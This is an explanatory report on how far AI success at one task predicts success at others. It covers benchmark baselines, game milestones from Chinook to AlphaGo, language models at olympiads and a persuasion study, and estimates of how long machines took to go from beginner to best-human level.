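# Superhuman AI, task by task: how far success at one task predicts success at others

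## What does it mean to say a machine is better than people at a task?

Since the 1990s, computer programs have overtaken the best human players or experts at draughts, chess, Go and, more recently, programming contests. Many people take this record as evidence that AI will surpass people at other tasks too. How strong that evidence is depends on exactly what surpassed people in each case.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. A language model, by contrast, learns from a very large collection of text and can attempt almost any task that can be put into words. In July 2026 an OpenAI system built around a general language model entered the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a programming contest in Japan that OpenAI sponsored. It solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best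 human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The same month, an investor gave the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and two other companies. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that all four got everything right by his own informal marking.

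The claim that a machine which beats people at one task "goes on to beat them at others" therefore has three readings, and it is easy to slide between them:

1. *The system reading.* The same trained program, left as it is, also beats people at other tasks.
2. *The method reading.* The same way of building and training programs, applied afresh to another task, yields a new program that beats people there.
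3. *The field reading.* Researchers somewhere, using whatever works, build a program that beats people at the other task.

Deep Blue is a counterexample to the system reading and no evidence at all against the field reading.

To test the system reading, someone has to try one model, unaltered, on a different task. OpenAI came close to this in 2025, when it entered the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The strongest model in its entry had just reached gold-medal level at the IMO, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports the company's statement that the model was not retrained in between. The entry finished behind five of 330 human contestants. In September 2025 OpenAI entered a group of general-purpose models in the International Collegiate Programming Contest, and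 Willison (2025) quotes one of its researchers as saying that the company had trained none of them for the event. They solved all twelve problems, one more than the best human team. Both claims about training come from OpenAI itself. Mathematics and programming contests are also similar, since both set short, self-contained problems with answers that a judge can check, so a model that does well at both has succeeded only on a narrow range of tasks.

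Evidence for the method reading is different because this reading allows retraining and concerns the recipe. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a recipe that starts with collecting 22,000 programming problems and training a language model on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then shifts the model towards attempts that earned reward. A fairly small model went from 130 points to 291 on the IOI 2025 problems. Having the model write, evaluate and revise many candidate solutions raised its score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. A larger system, specialised for the contest, then scored 535.4 out of 600 at IOI 2026 under the contestants' own limits on time, internet access and submissions, while the top human scored 498.27. This is strong evidence that the recipe works for programming contests. Evidence for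 the method reading would be stronger if the recipe also worked in another subject, and assessing the system reading would require knowing how well the specialised model does at other tasks.

The field reading is the least demanding. It requires only a list of tasks and the dates on which some machine passed people at each. Any success under the system reading also counts towards this list, but the list can be long even if no single system can do two of the tasks on it.

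### Who counts as "people"

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare systems with each other and with people. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes a benchmark as one or more datasets plus the metrics for measuring performance on them. A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on a benchmark under stated conditions.

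A comparison between a machine and people should state who the people were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, requires at least the number of participants and their qualifications, plus their field of expertise if the baseline is called "expert". For example, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes its participants as members of the general public, of various ages, jobs and levels of education, who came to a testing centre in San Francisco and played puzzle environments without instructions.

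The human baseline can depend on how the answers are scored, even when the people and their answers stay the same. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI obtained a human score for it from teams of strong undergraduates and subject experts, who had four and a half hours and internet access. After an adjustment for difficulty, Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts the human baseline at about 30% when averaged over teams, and at 52% when every problem solved by at least one team is counted. A model that scored 40% would be above the first baseline and below the second. Epoch AI also questions the adjustment, because the same weighting would give one AI model about 37% when its measured score on the full benchmark was 19%.

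A larger source of variation is the level of skill. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* sorts published baselines into four tiers:

- average person: crowd workers or other people without special training
- skilled generalist: someone with advanced education in a different field
- domain expert: a specialist with a doctorate in the field, or an expert professional
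- top performer: a Fields Medal mathematician, say, or the best result on record

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists two human baselines for it, 34.5% for crowd workers and 89.8% for domain experts. A model that answered 60% of the questions correctly would beat the crowd-worker baseline by about 25 points and trail the expert baseline by about 30, so it could accurately be reported as either outperforming humans or falling well short of them. The expert figure is also an estimate by the benchmark's creators, not a score that anyone actually got on the exam.

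Human baselines can differ even within the same tier. The same list has two domain-expert baselines for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions: 81.2% in the benchmark's own paper and 69.7% for specialists with doctorates whom OpenAI recruited. A model that scores 75% beats the second baseline but not the first. By the end of August 2026, the choice of baseline no longer mattered for the best models, because the top score had reached 94.6%, according to the Lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026).

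A *crossing* is the point at which the best machine result passes a named human tier. A machine is *superhuman* at a task if it does better than the best human result under the conditions of the comparison, which is a much stronger claim than that it has passed the average person or even the typical expert. Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 IMO, which most contestants never do, but they were not superhuman there because five teenagers beat them with perfect papers. The result at AtCoder in 2026 was superhuman, at least for that contest. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the machine solved two problems that none of the twelve human finalists, all among the best in the world, solved.

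A benchmark is *saturated* when top systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures saturation by comparing the spread of scores among the top models with the statistical uncertainty in those scores. On its index, where higher means more saturated, the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 scores 0.92. Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-level questions, scores only 0.22, because more than eleven points still separated the leading models when the study measured them. LiveBench scores even higher than MATH-500, at 0.99, though its top models all scored only about 79%. A benchmark can therefore stop distinguishing between models while they still get many questions wrong, and saturation alone is not evidence that machines have surpassed people.

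### Ratings for games

In chess or Go there is no answer key, and a player's result depends on the opponent. The usual measure is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength from which one can calculate the expected result between two players:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{opponent's rating} - \text{own rating})/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If two players have equal ratings, the exponent is zero and each has an expected score of $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. If one player is rated 400 points above the other, the exponent for the stronger player is $-400/400 = -1$, so that player's expected score is $1/(1 + 0.1) \approx 0.91$ and the weaker player's is about 0.09. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten, so an 800-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of about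 0.99.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it. If a chess program has played only other programs, its rating cannot be compared with a grandmaster's until games connect the two pools.

The same caution applies to the Arena leaderboard, where people compare the answers of two language models and vote for the better one. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model had an "Elo-like" score of 1,503 and OpenAI's had 1,481. If the scores follow the Elo formula, that 22-point gap means voters would prefer the leader about 53% of the time. No human writes answers for the Arena, so there is no human score to compare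 with, and even a very high score can't show that a model is better than people.

### How the well-known charts work

Much of the popular impression that AI keeps overtaking people comes from two charts. Both plot many benchmarks on one vertical axis, but in different ways.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, drew the ancestor of the more famous one, with the initial performance on each benchmark at −1 and human performance at 0. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 update by Kiela and three co-authors, who by then considered the old plot "hopelessly outdated", spells out the formula. For a result X,

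$$\frac{X - \text{human}}{|\text{start} - \text{human}|}$$

where "start" is the best baseline system in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* uses the same data, from 1998 to 2023, with the first system at −100 instead of −1. The lines climb from −100 towards the human line at 0, and many of them go through it.

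The AI Index chart shows the score of each year's best model as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means a score 5% above the baseline. The best model usually changes from year to year, so each line connects scores from different systems. The chart is therefore evidence of progress across the field rather than of improvement in a single system.

The choice of scale can change how large a model's lead over people looks. Suppose the human baseline is 90% and a new model scores 95%. On the AI Index scale, the model stands at about 106%. On Our World in Data's scale, it stands at +10 if the first system scored 40%, and at +50 if the first system scored 80%. The same five-point lead looks five times as large in the second case only because the first system was better. The choice of scale also affects slopes. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum,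 argues that reading speed-ups and turning points off such plots is meaningless unless the scores have natural units, and most do not. Dates of crossings are more reliable, since rescaling does not change when a line meets the human baseline.

However, these comparisons depend on whose scores set the human baseline. Our World in Data's chart sets every human score to 0. The published baselines for the benchmarks on it include HellaSwag's 95.6%, which is a majority vote of five crowd workers, GSM8K's 96.8%, which comes from annotators with at least a bachelor's degree who had passed a qualifying exam, and MMLU's expert figure, which is the estimate mentioned above. The model with 60% on MMLU would score 67% of the human baseline on an AI Index-style chart that used experts, and 174% on one that used crowd workers. The charts also don't show sample sizes. The 40% baseline for a skilled generalist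 on MATH, a set of competition problems, is the score of one computer science student. Kiela and colleagues warned in 2021 about the "narrow criteria used to define human performance".

Pooling scores makes this problem worse if different people took different tests. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put all its benchmarks on a single scale based on how difficult they were for AI, the average person ranked above the domain expert. Crowd workers had mostly taken common-sense tests, which were easy for people but hard for machines, while the experts had mostly taken hard science exams.

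A test with a maximum score limits how far a machine can outscore people. If the human baseline is 96.8%, a machine can reach at most 103% of human performance, even if it is vastly better than any person at the underlying skill. Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced perfect scores on the 2026 IMO problems, but seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, so the best result a machine could get was a tie with them. Elo ratings have no maximum, which is one reason claims about superhuman play in games are easier to make precise than claims about superhuman mathematics.

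*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around some of these problems. The researchers object that many baselines come from small samples of people who were easy to recruit. They would instead measure a question's difficulty by the share $p$ of the world population that would get it right, and set its level at $-\log_B p$ for some base $B$. With $B = 10$, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. "Above human level" would then refer to a definite fraction of humanity, and the same scale would apply to reasoning, comprehension and knowledge. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to extrapolate from the people who took each test. They check the extrapolations against subgroups with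 known results and report low errors for the best version, but extending the results from those test-takers to all of humanity still depends on what a language model has learned about people.

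## At which tasks have machines passed the best people, and when?

The earliest clear cases of machines passing the best people are in games, because a machine can play the reigning champion directly. Between 1994 and 2019, programs won titles or matches against champions or leading professionals at draughts, chess, Othello, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Go, poker and the video game Dota 2. Each program could do only the task it was built for. General language models began to beat human experts in 2025.

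### Draughts, chess and Othello

Chinook, a draughts program that Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues began building at the University of Alberta in 1989, was the first program to win a human world championship in any game, but it took the title without beating the champion in a match. The champion, Marion Tinsley, had lost only five games between 1950 and 1992. He won their first title match, in London in 1992, by four games to two, with 33 draws. In the 1994 rematch in Boston, Tinsley withdrew because of ill health after six draws, and Chinook became champion by forfeit. Doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later, and he died in April 1995. Chinook's developers acknowledged that the match had not settled which was stronger.

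The evidence that Chinook had passed everybody else is better. In January 1995 it beat Don Lafferty, whom its developers considered the second-strongest human, with one win, no losses and 31 draws. In 1994 and 1995 it lost one of 196 games against masters, grandmasters and commercial programs. Its rating was 80 points above the next-highest-rated player's, which under the Elo formula gives it an expected score of about 0.61 per game against that player.

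Chinook looked about 20 moves ahead, counting each player's move separately, and scored the resulting positions with a formula its team had tuned by hand. It could also look up the exact result of 148 billion endgame positions. The formula and the endgame tables were useless for any other game.

Deep Blue applied the same general approach to chess, with special-purpose chips and much more computing power. IBM's *Deep Blue* puts the machine's speed at 200 million positions per second and describes the 1997 match as the first in which a computer beat a reigning world chess champion under standard tournament controls. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½. Under the Elo formula, a player rated about 58 points above an opponent would average that score, but two equal players could easily produce it by chance over six games. The match therefore showed that a machine could beat the best human, but it was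 weak evidence that the machine was reliably better.

Kasparov also had virtually no information about Deep Blue to prepare with, while chess experts helped IBM's team tune the program and prepare its openings, according to *Frequently asked questions about the match*, a page for an Othello match held three months later.

The Othello match in August 1997 was much more one-sided, with Michael Buro's program Logistello beating Takeshi Murakami 6–0. According to *About the players*, Murakami had won the 1996 world championship. Logistello ran on an ordinary PC and examined about 160,000 positions per second, less than a thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. It had learned to evaluate positions by analysing millions of examples, and it built its own collection of openings by playing against itself. Buro, who called himself "a lousy Othello player", left the choice of openings to the program.

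Logistello's methods and hundreds of its games were public, so Murakami could prepare in a way Kasparov could not. The Othello result is stronger evidence of superhuman play than the chess result, though it is less well known and the prize money was $4,000 rather than $1.1 million.

### Jeopardy!

*Jeopardy!* is an American quiz show in which three contestants race to answer general-knowledge clues, many built on puns. They lose money for wrong answers, so they have to judge when to stay silent. In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings, who held the record of 74 straight wins, and Brad Rutter, another of the show's greatest champions, in a two-game televised match. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* gives the final totals as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

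Watson had no internet connection and relied on a stored collection of encyclopaedias, dictionaries, books and other texts. For each clue it generated many candidate answers, then ran hundreds of algorithms that scored the evidence for each answer. It combined the scores into a confidence estimate and buzzed only if the estimate was high enough. This took about three seconds.

For the match, IBM and the show's producers agreed to exclude some of the game's usual clues, namely those with pictures or sound and those for which the host has to explain special rules (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010, *Building Watson*). Ferrucci's team warned that one or two games are too few to measure question answering in a statistically meaningful way, partly because players can stake all their winnings on a single clue.

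Reaction time mattered too. Contestants may buzz only after a light comes on, and anyone who presses too early has to wait half a second before trying again. Oberman (2011) reported in *Computer creams human 'Jeopardy!' champs* that Watson won by beating its opponents to the buzzer "again and again". Watson therefore beat two champions at a combination of knowledge, judgement and speed.

It is less clear that Watson knew more than they did. The Computing Community Consortium (2011) reports that Jennings answered 62% of the clues during his winning streak and got 92% of those right. IBM's engineers thought a machine would need to answer about 70% of clues with more than 80% precision to compete with champions. Jennings's 62% includes only clues on which he won the buzzer, and he may well have known many of the others, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Watson also made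 mistakes a champion would be unlikely to make, such as answering "Toronto" to a clue about Chicago's airports in the category "US Cities".

### Go and poker

Go has far more legal moves in a typical position than chess, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring its positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined look-ahead search with neural networks that suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. The networks learned first from human games and then through self-play, in which the program plays against copies of itself.

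AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go in March 2016. Lee was one of the most successful players in the history of the game, but he was not ranked first at the time. In May 2017 a newer version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. The 2017 match better marks when AI passed the best human player, though the 2016 match is more famous. Both versions could play only Go.

In poker, players cannot see each other's cards and often bluff, so a program that plays predictably will lose. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent review of five task areas, reports that many programs dealt with this by using counterfactual regret minimisation. The program works through the game many times and calculates, at each decision, how much better it would have done with a different action. This difference is called regret, and the program shifts its play towards the actions where it is highest. In a two-player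 game, this process approaches a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

The method first succeeded at limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix bet sizes. The University of Alberta's Polaris, developed in 2007, narrowly lost to two professionals but beat a team of six. In 2015, Alberta's Cepheus came so close to a perfect strategy for the two-player game that the review calls it unbeatable.

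No-limit hold'em is a much larger game than limit hold'em because players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played against professionals in 2015. The professionals finished with more chips, but the difference was small enough to count as a statistical tie. Claudico made some strange bets, such as $19,000 to win a $700 pot. Its successor, Libratus, beat four professionals by a wide margin in 2017. Libratus added a technique for working out a better strategy for the end of a hand than it could calculate for the whole game.

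Libratus played against one opponent at a time, and the guarantee of not losing on average does not hold with three or more players. Pluribus, which Carnegie Mellon and Facebook presented in 2019, still learned its basic strategy through counterfactual regret minimisation. During play it looked a limited number of moves ahead and considered several ways its opponents might respond. It beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, which the review describes as the most widely played form of poker. Poker has no single recognised best player, and luck strongly affects short matches, so the claim for both programs is that they beat top professionals.

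### From purpose-built programs to general language models

Language models began to pass human baselines on written tests in about 2019. Stanford HAI reports that the best systems now meet or exceed the baselines on MMLU and on SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks. In 2025 they also reached or came close to the baselines on three harder tests: GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions; AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong school students; and MMMU, a set of university-level questions that combine text and images.

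None of these results shows a machine beating the best human, because SuperGLUE's human baseline comes largely from crowd workers and GPQA Diamond's human baselines are average scores for specialists.

The first models to pass SuperGLUE's human baseline were still partly purpose-built, because researchers had given them extra training on examples of each task. Later models could take many different tests with only written instructions, which made the system reading testable for the first time.

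AI has also made large advances in predicting protein structures and the weather, but the alternatives in those fields were laboratory instruments and physics-based programs, not people.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made an unusual effort to find strong human persuaders to compare with AI models. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned human persuader or AI model, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

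The effect of a persuader is the shift in agreement relative to the control group. The human groups achieved the following:

- 132 randomly recruited crowd workers: 4.7 points
- 87 lay people who had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants: 7.2 points
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions: 8.3 points
- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them: 6.9 points

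The AI models achieved about 13 points, 4.6 more than the debaters (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The debaters had chosen the policy proposals themselves. The researchers had paid each of them to prepare for about eight hours and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

A group average could hide a few people who are better than the machine, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 4.0 points below the AI average. The statistical model pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which makes outliers less likely. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI average, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance. The AI models were therefore probably better than every human persuader in these two experiments, but the study did not include politicians, negotiators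 or experienced salespeople.

The researchers then tried to close the gap in two ways. First, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The debaters' effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

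The researchers' other approach was to limit the AI to roughly human length and speed. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. With these limits on the AI, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The likely explanation is that the AI normally makes many more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and across all the human and AI conditions the number of claims strongly predicted the size of the effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Much of the AI's advantage therefore comes from typing speed, as some of Watson's came from its speed on the buzzer. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so humans could not use prepared text as a campaigner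 might. But speed is part of the task when a campaign holds its conversations by text, so a win that comes from speed still counts.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to the model Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Relative to the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

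These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The experiments don't show how persuasive the models would be in speech, face to face, or against someone the listener already knows and trusts.

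### The record in order

The last column of the table shows which tier of people the machine passed or, where it did not pass the best people, how close it came.

| Task | Year | System | Human opponent or baseline | Result | Conditions | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1994 | Chinook | Marion Tinsley | Six draws, then Tinsley withdrew | World title match | Best human, by forfeit |
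| Chess | 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 3½–2½ | Standard tournament controls | Best human |
| Othello | 1997 | Logistello | Takeshi Murakami | 6–0 | Program ran on an ordinary PC | Best human |
| *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | Watson | Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter | $77,147 to $24,000 and $21,600 | Two games, no picture or sound clues | Best humans |
| Atari video games | 2015 | DeepMind's DQN | A professional games tester | At least 75% of the tester's score on 29 of 49 games | Learned from screen images and score | Lesser tier |
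| Image classification (ImageNet) | 2015 | Microsoft's neural network | Reported human error rate of 5.1% | 4.94% error | 1,000 categories | Lesser tier |
| Go | 2016–17 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, then Ke Jie | 4–1, then 3–0 | Different versions of the program | Best human (2017) |
| Two-player no-limit poker | 2017 | Libratus | Four professionals | Won by a wide margin | One opponent at a time | Top professionals |
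| Dota 2 | 2019 | OpenAI Five | OG, the world champion team | 2–0 | Restricted choice of characters | Best humans |
| Six-player no-limit poker | 2019 | Pluribus | Professionals | Won decisively | Five opponents at a time | Top professionals |
| StarCraft II | 2019 | AlphaStar | Ranked online players | Above 99.8% of them | Limits on speed of action | Lesser tier |
| Stratego | 2022 | DeepNash | Expert online players | Top-three ranking | One online platform | Lesser tier |
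| Tests of language, knowledge and science | about 2019–25 | Successive language models | Crowd workers and specialists | Met or passed several baselines | Written questions with set answers | Lesser tier |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2025–26 | Several language models | School-age contestants | Gold-medal scores, then full marks | Some marking in 2026 was informal | Tie with the best |
| Programming contests | 2025–26 | OpenAI's systems | Student teams, then 12 elite finalists | 12 problems to 11, then 8,300 points to 4,300 | Short problems with automatic checks | Best humans |
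| Changing opinions by text | 2025–26 | Six language models | 56 elite debaters and others | 4.6 points ahead of the debaters | Conversations between strangers | Experts |
| Raising donations by text | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 professional canvassers | 21.3 pence to 6.6 pence | Donations of up to £1 | Experts |

In 11 of the table's 17 rows, the machine beat the best humans or leading professionals and experts. These wins can be sorted by the three readings, but the table can't give a success rate because it leaves out failed attempts.

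The wins at draughts, *Jeopardy!* and Go each came from a method that had not yet won at another task. Five other wins came from new programs built with a method that had already worked elsewhere. Deep Blue at chess and Logistello at Othello used look-ahead search, as Chinook had at draughts. Libratus used the method behind Cepheus, and Pluribus used it again. OpenAI Five learned through self-play, as AlphaGo had. These counts depend on how broadly one defines a method. Deep Blue's specialised chips and Logistello's self-taught evaluation were both large departures from Chinook, and counting them as new methods would change the totals to five new and three reused.

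Only the remaining three wins, in programming, opinion change and fundraising, support the system reading. The programming evidence is the weakest because it rests on OpenAI's own account of how it trained its 2025 entry. That entry's earlier successes were also on exams and at the Mathematical Olympiad, where it had not beaten the best people. The models in the opinion experiments came from families that had already passed human baselines on exams, and the researchers gave them only written instructions for the new task.

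Fundraising is the clearest case of a system succeeding at a second task. Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, later beat professional fundraisers when given different instructions. However, changing someone's opinion and asking them for money are closely related tasks, and both took place in text. None of the systems behind the eight wins up to 2019 won at a second task in the table.

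## How long does it take to get from ordinary human level to beyond the best human?

Chess programs had been beating steadily better players for about forty years when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Forecasts depend on how long such progress usually takes. If it takes a year or two, a machine that does a job about as well as an average worker will soon do it better than anyone, but if it takes decades, there will be a long period in which machines are useful at the job but the best people are still better.

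### The narrow-range argument

According to a well-known argument, AI will move quickly from ordinary human level to beyond the best human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, set out its central idea in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. In everyday life people deal only with other people, so intelligence seems to range from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end of a much longer scale. He reasoned that the two humans' brains have the same parts and differ by small adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from both by far more.

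The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom thought the gap between the village idiot and Einstein was probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom took seriously the possibility of a fast or moderately fast rise in machine intelligence, but he did not rule out a slow one. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and disagreed with it, because he thought Einstein belonged "way off on the right".

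The diagram alone does not say anything about time. To get a prediction from it, one has to argue roughly as follows:

1. All human brains have nearly the same design.
2. The difference in design between the least and most capable people is therefore small compared with the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.
3. The work needed to improve a machine is roughly proportional to the difference in design.
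4. Developers whose machine has reached the bottom of the human range therefore need little extra work to take it past the top.

Katja Grace, who studies the pace of AI progress, rejects step 3. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical. Some go hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely crawl because something in them is broken. A mechanic might fix a slow one in an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work. Someone who has built a first car from scratch and got it to crawl would need much longer to turn it into a rocket car, because they have done almost none of that design work.

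People may differ in the same way. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would vary in intelligence no matter how hard it was to design a better brain. Grace also points out that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one. Machines surpassed dead brains long ago, but nobody took that as a sign that they would soon surpass living ones.

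Her objection shows that the similarity of human brains is poor evidence that machines will get from ordinary human level to beyond the best human quickly, but it does not show that they will be slow. It makes more sense to look at how long machines have actually taken.

### How long past climbs took

AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, tried to determine when machines reached the level of a human beginner at each of several tasks, and when they passed the best people. The time between these two dates is the *crossing time*.

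| Task | Start | End | Crossing time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years | Early rating has no traceable source |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years | Start inferred from a demonstration |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years | Early strength is an informed guess |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 years | End is professional level, not the best human |
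| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996 | 2016 | 20 years | Start is already close to specialist level |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | "Beginners" were five acquaintances |

The starting dates are generally less reliable than the end dates, because nobody carefully measured programs that played badly. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia and warns of discrepancies there. It places beginner level at about 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated his program on television. According to a later history of the game, the program could easily beat novices. The end date is 1994, when Chinook won the title by forfeit. Even if either date were wrong by five years, the crossing would still have taken more than three decades.

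For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, uses estimates by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, because early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. She dates the end of the crossing to 2017. In October of that year, DeepMind announced a version of AlphaGo that had won 89 out of 100 games against the version that beat Ke Jie 3–0 in May. Three games were too few to prove that the May version was better than Ke Jie, but if it could win just 11% of its games against him, the new version should have won more than half. That is an easy threshold for a program that had just won all three games, though the argument assumes that results between programs carry over to games against people.

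The StarCraft figure is weaker. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases the starting date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, who believed that a program could beat a new player from the game's release in 1998. The end date is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional MaNa, who had apparently finished 13th in that year's world championship circuit, 5–0. The two dates also concern different games, because AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II.

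Many observers complained that AlphaStar had won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person could, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (October 2019) reported that the newer version ranked above 99.8% of players, so the best players were still ahead of it. The 21 years are therefore the time from beginner to professional level, and passing the best human would have taken longer.

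Image classification is the one task where the crossing was quick, taking about three years. The task is to name the object in a photograph, with five guesses allowed. To set the ordinary human level, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five people, whose accuracy ranged from 74% to 89% with a median of 81%. A neural network called AlexNet passed the median in 2012 with about 85%. In 2015 a network from Microsoft reached 95.5%, against 94.9% for the better of two people who had practised the categories. The crossing time depends on which beginner is used as the starting point. The best program in 2010 scored 72%, just short of the weakest of the five people, so starting from that person's level would give a crossing time of up to five years. AlexNet was still behind the strongest of the five in 2012, so starting from that person's level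 would give less than three years.

Programs had also been classifying images for more than 14 years before they reached the level of an untrained person. The three years therefore cover only the progress made after a much better method arrived.

Eye disease is close to the opposite case. Diabetes can damage the back of the eye, and doctors look for the damage in photographs. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with specialists on sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes they flag) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes they clear).

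- Average specialist: 82% sensitivity, 95% specificity
- First program, 1996: 88.4% and 83.5%
- Google's program, 2016: 97.5% and 93.4%

The 1996 program caught more disease than the average specialist, but it raised more than three times as many false alarms. Google's program did about as well as the eight specialists in its study. Johnson gives the duration as about ten years, but the dates are twenty years apart, so programs took two decades to make what looks like a small final improvement.

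Even then, one program's success did not carry over to the others. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven programs on 311,604 images from American veterans. The programs' sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders.

### The chess numbers

Chess allows a more exact treatment because both people and programs have Elo ratings. A human beginner is rated around 800. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program of about that strength existed in 1957, and it was probably also the first program that could play a complete game. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, above the highest rating that any person had reached by then, Kasparov's 2851. The average rate of progress was

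$$\frac{2902 - 800}{2006 - 1957} = \frac{2102}{49} \approx 43 \text{ points a year.}$$

At this rate, the time left before a program reaches 2902 depends heavily on where one starts counting:

| Starting level | Rating | Points to go | Years to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 2,102 | 49 |
| Average player | 1500 | 1,402 | 33 |
| Professional | 2200 | 702 | 16 |
| 400 points short of 2902 | 2502 | 400 | 9 |

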